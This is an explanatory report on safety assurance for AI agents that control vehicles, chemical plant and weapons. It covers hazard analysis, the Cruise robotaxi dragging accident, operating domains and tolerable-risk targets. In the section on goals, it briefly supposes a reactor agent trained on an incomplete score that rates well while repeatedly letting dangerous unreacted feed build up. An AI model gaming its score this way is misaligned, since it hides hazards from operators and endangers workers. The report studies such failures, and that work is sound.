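# Safety assurance for AI agents that control vehicles, industrial plant and weapons

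## AI agents that act on the physical world, and what safety assurance means

An AI agent is a system that takes in information, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without a person approving each one. Many agents act only on software, but a physical agent moves machinery, directly or through a controller, so its mistakes can injure or kill people. Examples include driverless taxis, some factory robots, some of the programs that run gas plants, and weapons that pick their own targets. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence others can check, that the risk from such an agent is acceptable for a particular use.

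Every physical agent runs a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, the agent interprets the measurements and chooses an action, and motors, brakes or valves carry it out. The sensors then measure the result and the loop repeats, many times a second in a car and perhaps once a minute in a chemical plant. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes this continuous feedback in its definition of the field. Feedback lets an agent correct small errors, but it can also compound them. If a car misjudges a bend and drifts, its cameras get an unfamiliar view of the road, which makes another misjudgement more likely. Physical actions are also hard to reverse. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, says that the best models still hallucinate and that nobody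 on the road can hit refresh to undo a mistake.

### Three designs

Driving software began as a chain of separate trained modules. One network found pedestrians, another tracked cars, another read traffic lights, and a planner combined their outputs. An "end-to-end" design instead trains a single network to turn camera pixels into steering commands. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports from an expert panel at the SAE World Congress, a vehicle engineering conference, that the industry is moving towards end-to-end designs. These compute more efficiently but are harder to interpret, so they need more testing afterwards.

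Waymo's taxis fall somewhere between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that merges data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a picture of the objects around the car. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets the same scene. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, it can prompt the car to turn round. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path, which a separate layer checks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo trains its model end to end, as Tesla does, so the choice is no longer simply between separate modules and one network. Waymo has kept readable intermediate outputs, such as objects and lanes, which make a proposed path easier to check. The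 checking layer applies fixed physical limits and traffic laws, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as AI-based too, so it is unclear how independent its failures are of those in the rest of the system.

The AI has full authority over the driving. Nobody sits at the wheel, and the car turns and brakes without a person's approval. The AI has this authority only inside its operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which its makers declare it fit.

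Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In June 2026 BMW Group (2026) announced a project with the humanoid robot Figure 03 at its car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot puts incoming parts into the order the assembly line needs, a job called sequencing. According to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, a model called Helix 02 uses camera pixels to coordinate the robot's hands, arms, torso and feet, so that it can handle parts while stepping and pull a heavy cart. The AI therefore controls how the whole body moves, while people decide what job it does and where. The deployment is small. Figure describes a first demonstration, and Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* describes a test. Robot makers' claims also need checking. In February 2025 Figure's founder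 wrote of a fleet performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW, but a BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that one robot at a time was moving parts, outside production hours.

A language-model agent uses a large language model to produce its plans or commands. Such models are usually too slow to control a valve or motor moment by moment, so engineers place them above an ordinary controller, a simple, fast device that holds a temperature, flow or position at a chosen value, called the set-point. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) shows one way to connect the two. A software component translates the controllers' raw signals into labelled events. The agents read these events and respond with commands in a fixed format.

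The Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California whose light serves dozens of experiments at once, has had such an agent in its control room since 2025. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a user asked in ordinary English how the beam's size changes as certain magnets open and close. The agent drew up a plan, found the right control channels in a database of about 10,000, and checked three days of records to determine each magnet's range. It then wrote and ran a script that moved each magnet through that range in 30 steps and back. The agent took minutes to do preparation that would have taken an expert hours.

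Here the AI has much less authority than in a Waymo taxi. The laboratory requires an operator to approve anything that writes to the control system, which still enforces the limits that apply to human operators. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) argues that human approval should be mandatory for every safety-critical action on accelerators and reactors. But operators at the Advanced Light Source approve whole scripts, and one script contains dozens of movements, so even here no one approves each movement.

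The owner of an AI agent chooses how much authority to give it, and the design does not settle that choice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a scale that runs from recommending, through acting under approval, to changing things directly. Process plants now use agents across most of this scale. The chemical company Evonik reported in November 2026 that AI at its sites in Marl and Antwerp recommends efficient settings and the operator decides. Honeywell (2026) has shown agents in a petrochemical control room in Abu Dhabi that make recommendations and some decisions of their own. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, agents control a gas-cleaning unit directly, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025). These agents are not language models. The supplier, Yokogawa, trained them by reinforcement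 learning, which is trial and error against a score. The trade magazine Hydrocarbon Engineering adds that Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions.

### Why conventional safety engineering fits badly

Engineers have a well-tried routine for making the software in aircraft, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems safe. They list the ways the machine could do harm, specify what the software must do in each situation, write code to match, and test it against every line of the specification. The routine has worked well. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, reports that at the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal crash.

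The routine depends on the specification. An engineer can write one for anti-lock brakes, such as "when a wheel slips by more than a given amount, release the brake pressure within a set number of milliseconds." A reviewer can then find and check the code that does this. Nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers train a network to recognize them. They can then give the reviewer only the training examples and the millions or billions of numbers that the training adjusted, and the reviewer can't tell by reading those numbers which pedestrian the network will miss.

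Testing on more examples helps less than one might expect. The National Academies explain that engineers struggle even to define what it would mean for training data to cover the situations a vehicle could meet on the road, because almost every image is very different from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Existing networks are also poor at detecting inputs unlike anything in their training data, and small, deliberate changes to an input can cause errors. In one well-known case, an alteration too faint for a person to notice made an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich.

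According to the same study, an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, an older image-recognition benchmark, while the target in safety standards for critical subsystems is a failure rate below one in a billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the first figure is mistakes per picture and the second is dangerous failures per hour of operation. A car also captures the same pedestrian in many successive frames and through several sensors, which gives it more chances to detect them. But a network that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next as well, so multiplying the per-frame error rates together cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

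Most existing safety standards do not directly address machine learning, and a few forbid some uses of it. The safety engineers on the panel that Li and colleagues summarise would keep hazard analysis, traceable requirements and layers of protection, and extend them to software whose behaviour depends on data. Since no one can list every situation, confidence has to come from several kinds of evidence together: scenario tests, simulation, field data, monitors that run during operation, and clear operating limits.

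### What assurance means

The basic terms come from international standards. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to injury or death in unfavourable circumstances. A car drifting over the centre line is in a hazardous state even if nothing is coming the other way. Risk combines how often harm happens with how bad it is. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context. No system is free of risk, and the National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable level.

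A safe state is the condition that people or protective equipment put a machine into when it cannot continue safely. For a taxi, this may be a stop at the roadside. Switching a machine off does not always make it safe, because a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power and a hot chemical reactor still needs cooling.

Safety assurance is justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use. The stated use matters because a vehicle's record of driving safely in Phoenix is no evidence that it can drive safely in snow. Confidence is justified when it rests on reasons that an outsider can inspect, which engineers usually set out in a document called a safety case. Assurance therefore describes what people know about a system's risk. Two identical robots carry the same risk even if only one has been thoroughly tested, but people can say what that risk is only for the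 tested one.

Zhu and Cai distinguish between an agent's competence, the range of actions open to it, and assurance of its safety, and they find that developers document the first two more often than the third. A highly capable agent with unrestricted access to a laboratory may deserve less trust than a mediocre one that can run only approved procedures behind interlocks. One successful demonstration proves that an agent can do a task, but it doesn't establish how often the agent fails.

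High average reliability is not enough to establish safety, because an average counts all failures equally. Anthropic offers a common interface through which language-model agents can read and set laboratory and factory devices within enforced limits. One early user, the quantum-computing company QuEra, had an agent develop a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3 per cent of the time without human help. Its failures waste somebody's time, but a controller that rescued an overheating reactor at the same rate would fail in about one emergency in 140. An average also does not show which failures occurred. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the Figure 02 robot loaded more than 90,000 parts, and heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* gives the target as more than 99 per cent of parts correctly placed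 in each shift. A robot could meet that target and still misplace almost 900 of 90,000 parts. Whether that is a safety problem depends on the consequences of each misplaced part, which the percentage does not measure.

### Vehicles, plants and weapons

Vehicles produce more safety evidence than industrial plant or weapons. Waymo (2026) counted more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, on open roads with weather, roadworks and other people's bad driving. Crashes are frequent enough to count, and most are survivable. Because the cars run the same driving software, engineers can learn something about all of them from each mile one car drives, but any fault in the software is also present in every car.

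A chemical plant is more orderly, because its owners designed it, filled it with instruments and know most of the chemistry. But its worst accidents are so rare and so severe that operators cannot wait for accident statistics before judging its safety. Plants also differ, so good years at Fadhili prove little about the next site. Evonik notes that past operating data capture only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, and that some states have never occurred. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios to fill the gaps. Safety assurance in a plant therefore relies much more on analysis and separate safeguards than on a track record.

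Some assumptions that hold for vehicles and industrial plant fail for weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Because it is meant to cause harm, safety has the narrower meaning of not harming civilians, friendly troops or the crew. The National Academies observe that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service. It is also unclear which state is safe, since an air-defence system that holds its fire may let a missile through. Most importantly, an enemy will search for inputs that fool the weapon and reuse those that work. Failure rates measured on a test range are a reliable guide only if later conditions are similar, and an enemy has every reason to change those conditions.

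### The reactor case

An invented example of a chemical reactor lets us put numbers on these ideas. The reaction gives off heat, and heat speeds it up. The temperature stays steady as long as cooling removes heat as fast as the reaction makes it. If the feed comes in too fast or the cooling is too weak, the reaction "runs away", heating itself and accelerating as pressure climbs until the vessel bursts and kills the operators nearby. An AI agent reads the temperature and pressure and sends set-points for feed rate and cooling to the ordinary controller, without a person approving each one.

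Two safeguards stand behind it. An automatic trip shuts off the feed when the temperature passes a limit, and a relief valve opens when the pressure does. A "demand" is an occasion on which a safeguard has to work. The assumed figures are these:

- The agent makes one dangerous set-point error a year.
- The trip fails once in 100 demands, and so does the relief valve.
- A runaway follows four minutes after the error if nothing intervenes.
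- The tolerable frequency is one fatal runaway in 100,000 years.

The set-up is realistic. The agents at Fadhili already control a process unit directly, and *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model agents read the sensors of an industrial temperature system and adjusted its settings in real time.

If the agent sends a new set-point every minute, it sends about 526,000 a year. If one of those is dangerously wrong, the other 99.9998 per cent are safe, but with no trip, no valve and nobody watching, the reactor would still run away about once a year, which is 100,000 times the tolerable frequency.

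## Finding the ways an agent can cause physical harm

The reactor agent's rate of one dangerous error a year is an assumption. To estimate the real rate, engineers would first have to find out which set-points are dangerous and in what circumstances. This work is called hazard analysis.

In the older methods, an analyst lists the components, estimates how each could break and how often, and combines the numbers. This suits valves and relays, which wear out at fairly steady rates, but it works less well when one part's failure affects another. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A ventilation system should have cleared the smoke, but the battery malfunction also cut that system's power.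 The older methods suit software least, because software does not wear out and can cause an accident while every part works as its designers intended.

### One command in the reactor

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the four-step method the handbook teaches, treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when the software, people and organisations controlling a system fail to keep it within safe limits, even if nothing has broken.

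Analysts first identify the losses, meaning outcomes that somebody cannot accept. For the reactor, these include dead or injured operators and a wrecked plant. Analysts then identify the hazards, which they state for the system as a whole. One hazard is that the reaction makes heat faster than the cooling removes it. A failed cooling pump is only one cause of this, and an analyst who starts with the pump will tend to overlook the others. They then rewrite the hazard as a safety constraint, which is that the cooling must remove heat as fast as the reaction makes it. A second constraint is that if the cooling falls behind, the plant must detect the imbalance and stop the reaction before the vessel bursts.

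The second step is to draw the control loop, from the agent through the ordinary controller to the valves, and back through the thermometers and pressure gauges. The drawing also includes the agent's estimate of the reactor's condition, such as its temperature and how much unreacted feed it holds. STPA calls this estimate the process model. In lecture slides on the method, Thomas (2013) notes that accidents often occur when the process model is incorrect. The agent then chooses a command that suits its estimate but may be wrong for the reactor's actual condition.

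In the third step, for each command, analysts ask whether harm follows if it is missing, given wrongly, mistimed, or held for the wrong length of time. The answers for "increase cooling" are as follows.

| How the command goes wrong | What happens in the reactor |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent raises the feed rate and leaves the cooling alone. Heat builds up and the reaction runs away after four minutes. |
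| Given wrongly | The agent raises cooling when the reaction is already too cool. The reaction slows and unreacted feed collects in the vessel. When the temperature recovers, the feed reacts all at once. |
| Mistimed | The agent raises cooling five minutes after raising the feed, a minute after the runaway began. |
| Held too briefly | The agent restores normal cooling as soon as the temperature dips. Plenty of unreacted feed remains, and the temperature climbs again. |
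| Held too long | The reaction goes cold and feed collects, as it does when the command is given wrongly. |

Too much cooling may be the worst error in the table, even though more cooling seems safe, because it can let unreacted feed build up in the vessel. The automatic trip works by shutting off the feed, which does little if a large amount is already in the vessel. The trip's assumed failure rate of one in 100 depends on the reaction stopping when the feed is cut. The designers have to ensure that it does, for example by limiting how much unreacted feed can build up. Braking a car can also seem safe but cause harm. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, from General Motors' driverless-taxi company, warns that unexpected braking may cause a close-following vehicle to run into the car from behind.

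In the last step, engineers look for reasons why the agent might give a harmful command, or why a good command might have no effect. Residue on a thermometer could make it read low, so that the agent doesn't command the cooling that is needed. Or the agent could command more cooling when the pump is already at full power. An agent that sends a set-point every minute has about four chances to correct itself before the runaway, but a fouled thermometer would spoil all four. A trip that reads the same thermometer will fail too. Engineers turn each scenario into a requirement or a test, such as "raise cooling before feed" or "give the trip its own thermometer".

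Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They advocate the method, and for details they cite presentations at workshops devoted to it, so the claim deserves some caution. STPA also doesn't estimate frequencies, so it can reveal the over-cooling problem but not whether it would arise once a year or once a century. It depends on analysts thinking of the right circumstances, which is easier if they know how agents have gone wrong before.

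### Wrong information about the surroundings or the machine

Many harmful commands start with misperception. If the network misses or mislabels a person, the planner cannot account for them correctly. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman wheeling a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, after its software had classified her as several different things in turn.

The newest general-purpose models still make basic visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The first question in each family had to be simple, solvable without expertise and absurd for a leading model to get wrong, and at least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four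 tries.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. All five solved every family at least once, so the drop reflects inconsistency rather than inability. The lower figure is more relevant for a machine that makes the same kind of judgement thousands of times a day.

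Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses in perception. More reasoning time is therefore a poor remedy for a robot that misreads a scene, even when the robot has that time.

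These scores are not accident rates. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so the models they tested would presumably do better on a random sample of easy questions. The test also consists of single questions, with no tools and no chance to act and look again. It therefore leaves out the repeated observations that let a car recover from one bad reading, and the feedback through which one mistake leads to another. It also doesn't measure whether a model would answer fast enough for a moving machine. The score is an average, so it gives every error equal weight. Benchmarks built for robots come closer to the conditions of controlling a machine.

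Unfamiliar situations cause a different kind of error. The sensors may read correctly, but the designers or the training data never covered the situation, and a neural network will usually produce an output anyway. The situation can be an ordinary one, as in an example from the STPA handbook that did not involve AI. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers parked the cars on ferries, the devices worked as designed and disabled them all once the ferries moved. Nobody could leave until enough tow trucks arrived.

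An agent can also be wrong about the state of its own machine. The Mars Polar Lander carried software that shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected the ground. Engineers expected the legs to produce false signals as they unfolded, but nobody wrote this into the software's requirements. The developers had started the software early to spread the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. In later slides, Thomas (2024) describes this kind of error as a "disable thruster" command that the computer gives in the air because its process model wrongly shows the spacecraft on the ground. The reactor agent would make the same error if it recorded the cooling valve as open because it had ordered it to open, when the valve had stuck shut.

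### Goals and instructions that leave something out

An agent with accurate information can still do harm if its goal omits a constraint that people take for granted. Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target. The weapons software was designed to choose a better-placed missile in such cases, so it fired a live one. The software had no rule against replacing a dummy with a live missile, and apparently nobody involved in the test knew that it could.

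The same thing can happen when engineers train an agent to maximise a score. If the reactor agent's score rewards output and penalises high temperature but ignores unreacted feed, training won't teach the agent to avoid the over-cooling error. It could score well for months while repeatedly letting unreacted feed build up in the vessel.

Instructions can be incomplete in the same way. Developers train language models to refuse requests that sound harmful, but *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that harmless wording can still lead to a dangerous movement. A filter that reads only the text cannot predict whether a robot arm will hit someone. Similarly, an agent told to "finish this batch by six" might raise the feed rate beyond what the cooling can handle.

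People also give unsafe instructions when they misunderstand the machine. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore would not deploy the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy and called for high engine power. The engines delivered it, and the aircraft accelerated forward and eventually hit a highway embankment. Following the pilots' command exactly did not prevent the accident, because the command was safe only if the reversers had deployed.

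### The Cruise accident

When an agent meets something it cannot handle, it usually switches to a fallback, such as pulling over. The fallback is also a command, and can itself cause harm. The best-documented case is an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's investigation of it and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from both.

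At about 9.30 pm, an empty driverless Cruise taxi waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off across the junction. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the taxi's lane, and in that time the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour, because its software predicted that she would be clear before it arrived. She did clear the lane in time, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

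| Seconds before or after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.8 before | The taxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan meet, but its software does not consider that they might collide. |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| 2.0 before | The taxi's software stops tracking her reliably. |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. The taxi is doing 18.4 mph. |
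| 0.25 before | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 after | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 after | It starts moving again, to pull over, and drags her underneath. |
| 5.8 after | A mismatch in wheel rotation makes the software stop the car. |
| 8.8 after | The taxi comes to rest, about 20 feet further on. |

The taxi stopped for a twentieth of a second. Its software chose what to do after a crash partly by estimating where the car had been hit. The woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar. Only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, remained in view, and the software classified the crash as a side impact. After a frontal impact the taxi would have stayed where it was, but after a side impact its rules required it to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that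 lane, but because its map mislabelled the lane's edge, the software did not accept the position and the taxi drove on.

A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never identified them. The taxi stopped dragging her because the software treated the wheel mismatch as a fault in the vehicle. Without the mismatch, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

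Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Recognising the woman as a pedestrian would not have been enough to keep the taxi still, because the software already treated anything the car hit, other than a vehicle, as a possible person. The design allowed the car to move off after hitting a possible person if the impact seemed to be from the side. "Pull over" is a harmful command when someone may be under the car, but nobody had ruled it out for that situation. STPA's third step is meant to identify such commands.

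The taxi was trying to reach a stopped position that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the name overstates how safe the position is, and proposes that a car should not move after a crash until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, when the taxi was already pulling over, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for their confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging entirely. Stationary taxis block traffic, and San Francisco had criticised Cruise heavily for that, which Koopman suspects influenced the design. But blocking traffic for a few minutes is justified when someone may be trapped.

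It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent's summary suggests that it may not have been able to, while Koopman, citing a later page of the same analysis, writes that braking the moment she entered the lane would have prevented contact. At 18.4 miles an hour, a car covers 27 feet a second and needs about 14 feet to stop if it brakes hard on a dry road (at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity). The taxi had 21.5 feet, which by a rough calculation left about a quarter of a second for the software and brakes to react. No human driver could react that quickly. A computer might, but the taxi took about half a second just to command the brakes.

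The taxi had a better opportunity four seconds earlier, when the predicted paths met and it could have slowed down. Exponent lists the failure to anticipate her return to the lane as a contributing factor. Hazard analysis exists partly to stop developers from dismissing scenarios on instinct, and some Cruise staff called this one an "insane hypothetical". NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, also opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, citing two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

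The woman survived with severe injuries. Remote staff saw or heard the dragging within seconds, but the information did not reach the crisis team, which had to work it out from data more than six hours later. By the time Cruise met officials that day, over 100 employees knew. Cruise's representatives discussed the dragging with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments. But with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles, they relied on a video to show the dragging, played it over a faulty connection, and did not mention the dragging themselves. The law firm found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, and the chief executive later resigned.

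### One fault in every machine

Every vehicle in a fleet runs a copy of the same software, so all of them would respond in the same way to the same circumstances, whereas one human driver's misjudgement of a crash does not spread to other drivers. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 units and listed all of them as having the defect. The affected software dated back to October 2021. By Cruise's count, the accident was its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles, so the fault could have been in the fleet for up to two years without hurting anyone, because it needed a person lying low in front of the car, which is rare.

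Cruise had already issued one software recall that year, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, after one of its driverless cars collided with a city bus in March. Waymo later had to correct its whole fleet's behaviour around stopped school buses. When cars share software, one update can repair them all, and Cruise reported that with its new version the taxi would have stayed where it was. But a bad update also reaches every car. If 50 plants used the same reactor agent, an update that made it overlook unreacted feed would put all 50 at risk on the same day.

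### Tampering

The causes so far have all been accidents or oversights, but people can also interfere deliberately with an agent's sensors, data or instructions. Feng and colleagues note that the physical result may be the same. A lidar sensor can miss an obstacle because of an unlucky reflection or because someone aimed a laser at it. Analysts can therefore keep the same list of hazards and add tampering to the possible causes of each one. For example, a false temperature reading that endangers the reactor could come from an intruder as well as from residue on the thermometer.

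The difference is in the probabilities, because the reactor's figure of one failure in 100 demands covers only chance failures. An intruder, like an enemy facing a weapon, can choose the moment and repeat whatever works, and could also interfere with several safeguards at once.

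## Setting the operating limits and the acceptable risk

Hazard analysis shows which commands are dangerous, and when. Engineers then have to decide the conditions in which the agent may operate and what rate of harm they will accept there. They need to set the conditions first, because a risk figure for a driverless taxi means little without knowing which roads, speeds and weather it covers.

### Writing an operating domain

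An operating domain has to be specific enough for a machine to check. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the manufacturer of a self-parking car to set a top speed of at most 30 km/h to suit the car park, and to declare whether people may be inside the car. If they may not, the system must work only when the car holds no person or animal. The manufacturer also specifies the smallest road user the system can detect, in effect the smallest child, and the car must keep a safe distance based on that size.

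The table sets this domain beside two illustrations: the reactor agent, and an invented gun that defends a ship against missiles.

| | Self-parking car | Reactor agent | Ship's gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Car parks that fit the declared domain | One reactor, making one product | Open sea, away from ports and air routes |
| Speed | Up to 30 km/h | Feed rates that engineers have tested | Targets approaching low and fast |
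| Weather and other conditions | Declared limits on rain, fog and light | Known feed composition, thermometers that agree | Weather in which the radar works reliably |
| People present | Occupants allowed or not, as declared | Nobody doing maintenance on the reactor | No friendly aircraft or boats in the line of fire |
| Permitted actions | Drive and park, starting and finishing only at set places | Change feed and cooling, but never the trip's settings | Fire at incoming missiles, but not at anything moving away |
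| Response on leaving the domain | Stop and stay stopped | Cut the feed, keep cooling, alert the operator | Stop firing and return control to the crew |

The machine also has to detect when it is leaving its operating limits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles more generally, lists conditions that a car must recognise: rain and snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area. The car must also anticipate when it will leave those limits. The regulation calls for a gentle stop, with braking of no more than 4 metres per second squared unless there is a severe failure. At 50 km/h, a car braking at that rate needs about 24 metres and three and a half seconds to stop, so it has to start braking before it reaches the boundary.

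When the car reaches its operating limits, it must stop in the safest possible place and warn its operator, if it has one. It may leave only after its own checks, or an operator, confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Letting the car rely on its own checks alone is a weakness, because they would have been little help to the woman under the Cruise taxi.

A car that stopped at every doubtful reading would block traffic. The parking rules therefore let it continue if it only seemed to leave its domain, for example because of a brief positioning error, and the system then confirms that it is still inside. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that every automated car should aim for a safe and legal stopping place after leaving its domain, even if the design includes a person ready to take over. A British paper from September 2026, listed by the regulation-tracking site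 GlobalAutoRegs, still includes the definition of the safe stopped condition among the open questions.

In the reactor, instruments detect when the agent has left its operating limits. If two thermometers give different readings, the agent no longer knows the temperature, and the plant should treat this as leaving the limits even if both readings look normal. An error leads to a runaway reaction in four minutes, so the response has to be automatic, with an operator alarm in addition. For the ship's gun, holding fire is right when the ship enters port but may be fatal if the radar fails during an attack, so the crew has to decide beforehand who takes over and how quickly.

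A written operating domain covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. Narrowing the domain is an easy way to remove many hazards, but some risk remains inside it, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

### A fixed number, or as low as is reasonable

The simplest target is a fixed rate of harm. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Engineers can divide such a figure among the brakes, sensors and software, and calculate whether a design meets it. The Commission's figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is no higher than in comparable transport.

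The UK government decided against setting a numerical safety target for self-driving cars. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the principles for authorising these cars, argues that early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. Death rates also differ between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. These problems make it hard to prove that a car meets a target, but they are weaker reasons against using a target in design. A fixed target also gives companies no reason to make their cars safer once they have met it, even when a cheap improvement would save lives.

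British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this law, published risk limits in 2001. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer has to show that further reductions are not reasonably practicable.

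These limits help justify the reactor's target of one fatal runaway in 100,000 years. An operator is at work for about a fifth of the hours in a year, so if a runaway killed everyone on shift, the operator's risk of death from one would be about 1 in 500,000 a year. That is one five-hundredth of HSE's limit and twice the level it calls broadly acceptable. The margin below the limit is useful because the limit covers all the dangers of the job. Twenty hazards of this size would bring the operator's risk to 1 in 25,000 a year. If the target were one runaway in 1,000 years, five hazards of that larger size would reach the limit.

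The reactor's owner must still ask whether reducing the risk further is practicable. Suppose that a runaway kills three people and the owner values preventing each death at £2 million. At the target frequency, the expected loss of life is valued at £60 a year, or £1,500 over 25 years. If "grossly more" means ten times as much, the owner should pay up to £15,000 to remove the risk entirely. A £5,000 thermometer that removed most of it would be required, but a £1 million redesign would not. With no safeguards and one runaway a year, the expected loss would be £6 million a year, and the redesign would clearly be justified.

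The method adapts as safeguards get cheaper. But it relies on estimates and on a price for a life, and the owner has an interest in keeping both low. It works best when there is a firm upper limit on risk and an outsider checks the calculations.

### Comparing the machine with people

Society already accepts the risk that human drivers impose, so regulators can require that an automated car pose no greater risk. The EU regulation uses this comparison, defining unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. If cars that meet this standard replace average drivers, deaths should not rise.

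But the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such drivers do a tenth of the driving and cause half the deaths. The death rate for everyone else is then 56 per cent of the average, so a car that matched the average would be much more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. The average also changes. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, so a car approved for matching the 2024 figure would have been worse than average a year later.

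The alternative is to compare the car with a competent and careful human driver. The Department for Transport favours this standard because it excludes impaired and distracted driving. In workshops the department commissioned, people accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than that of the average driver, but they found the phrase "competent and careful" ambiguous. In an earlier British consultation, 56 per cent of respondents favoured the standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

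The United Nations' draft rules for automated driving set the same standard, requiring as a general concept that a system deliver safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". According to the United Nations (2026), the draft becomes Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

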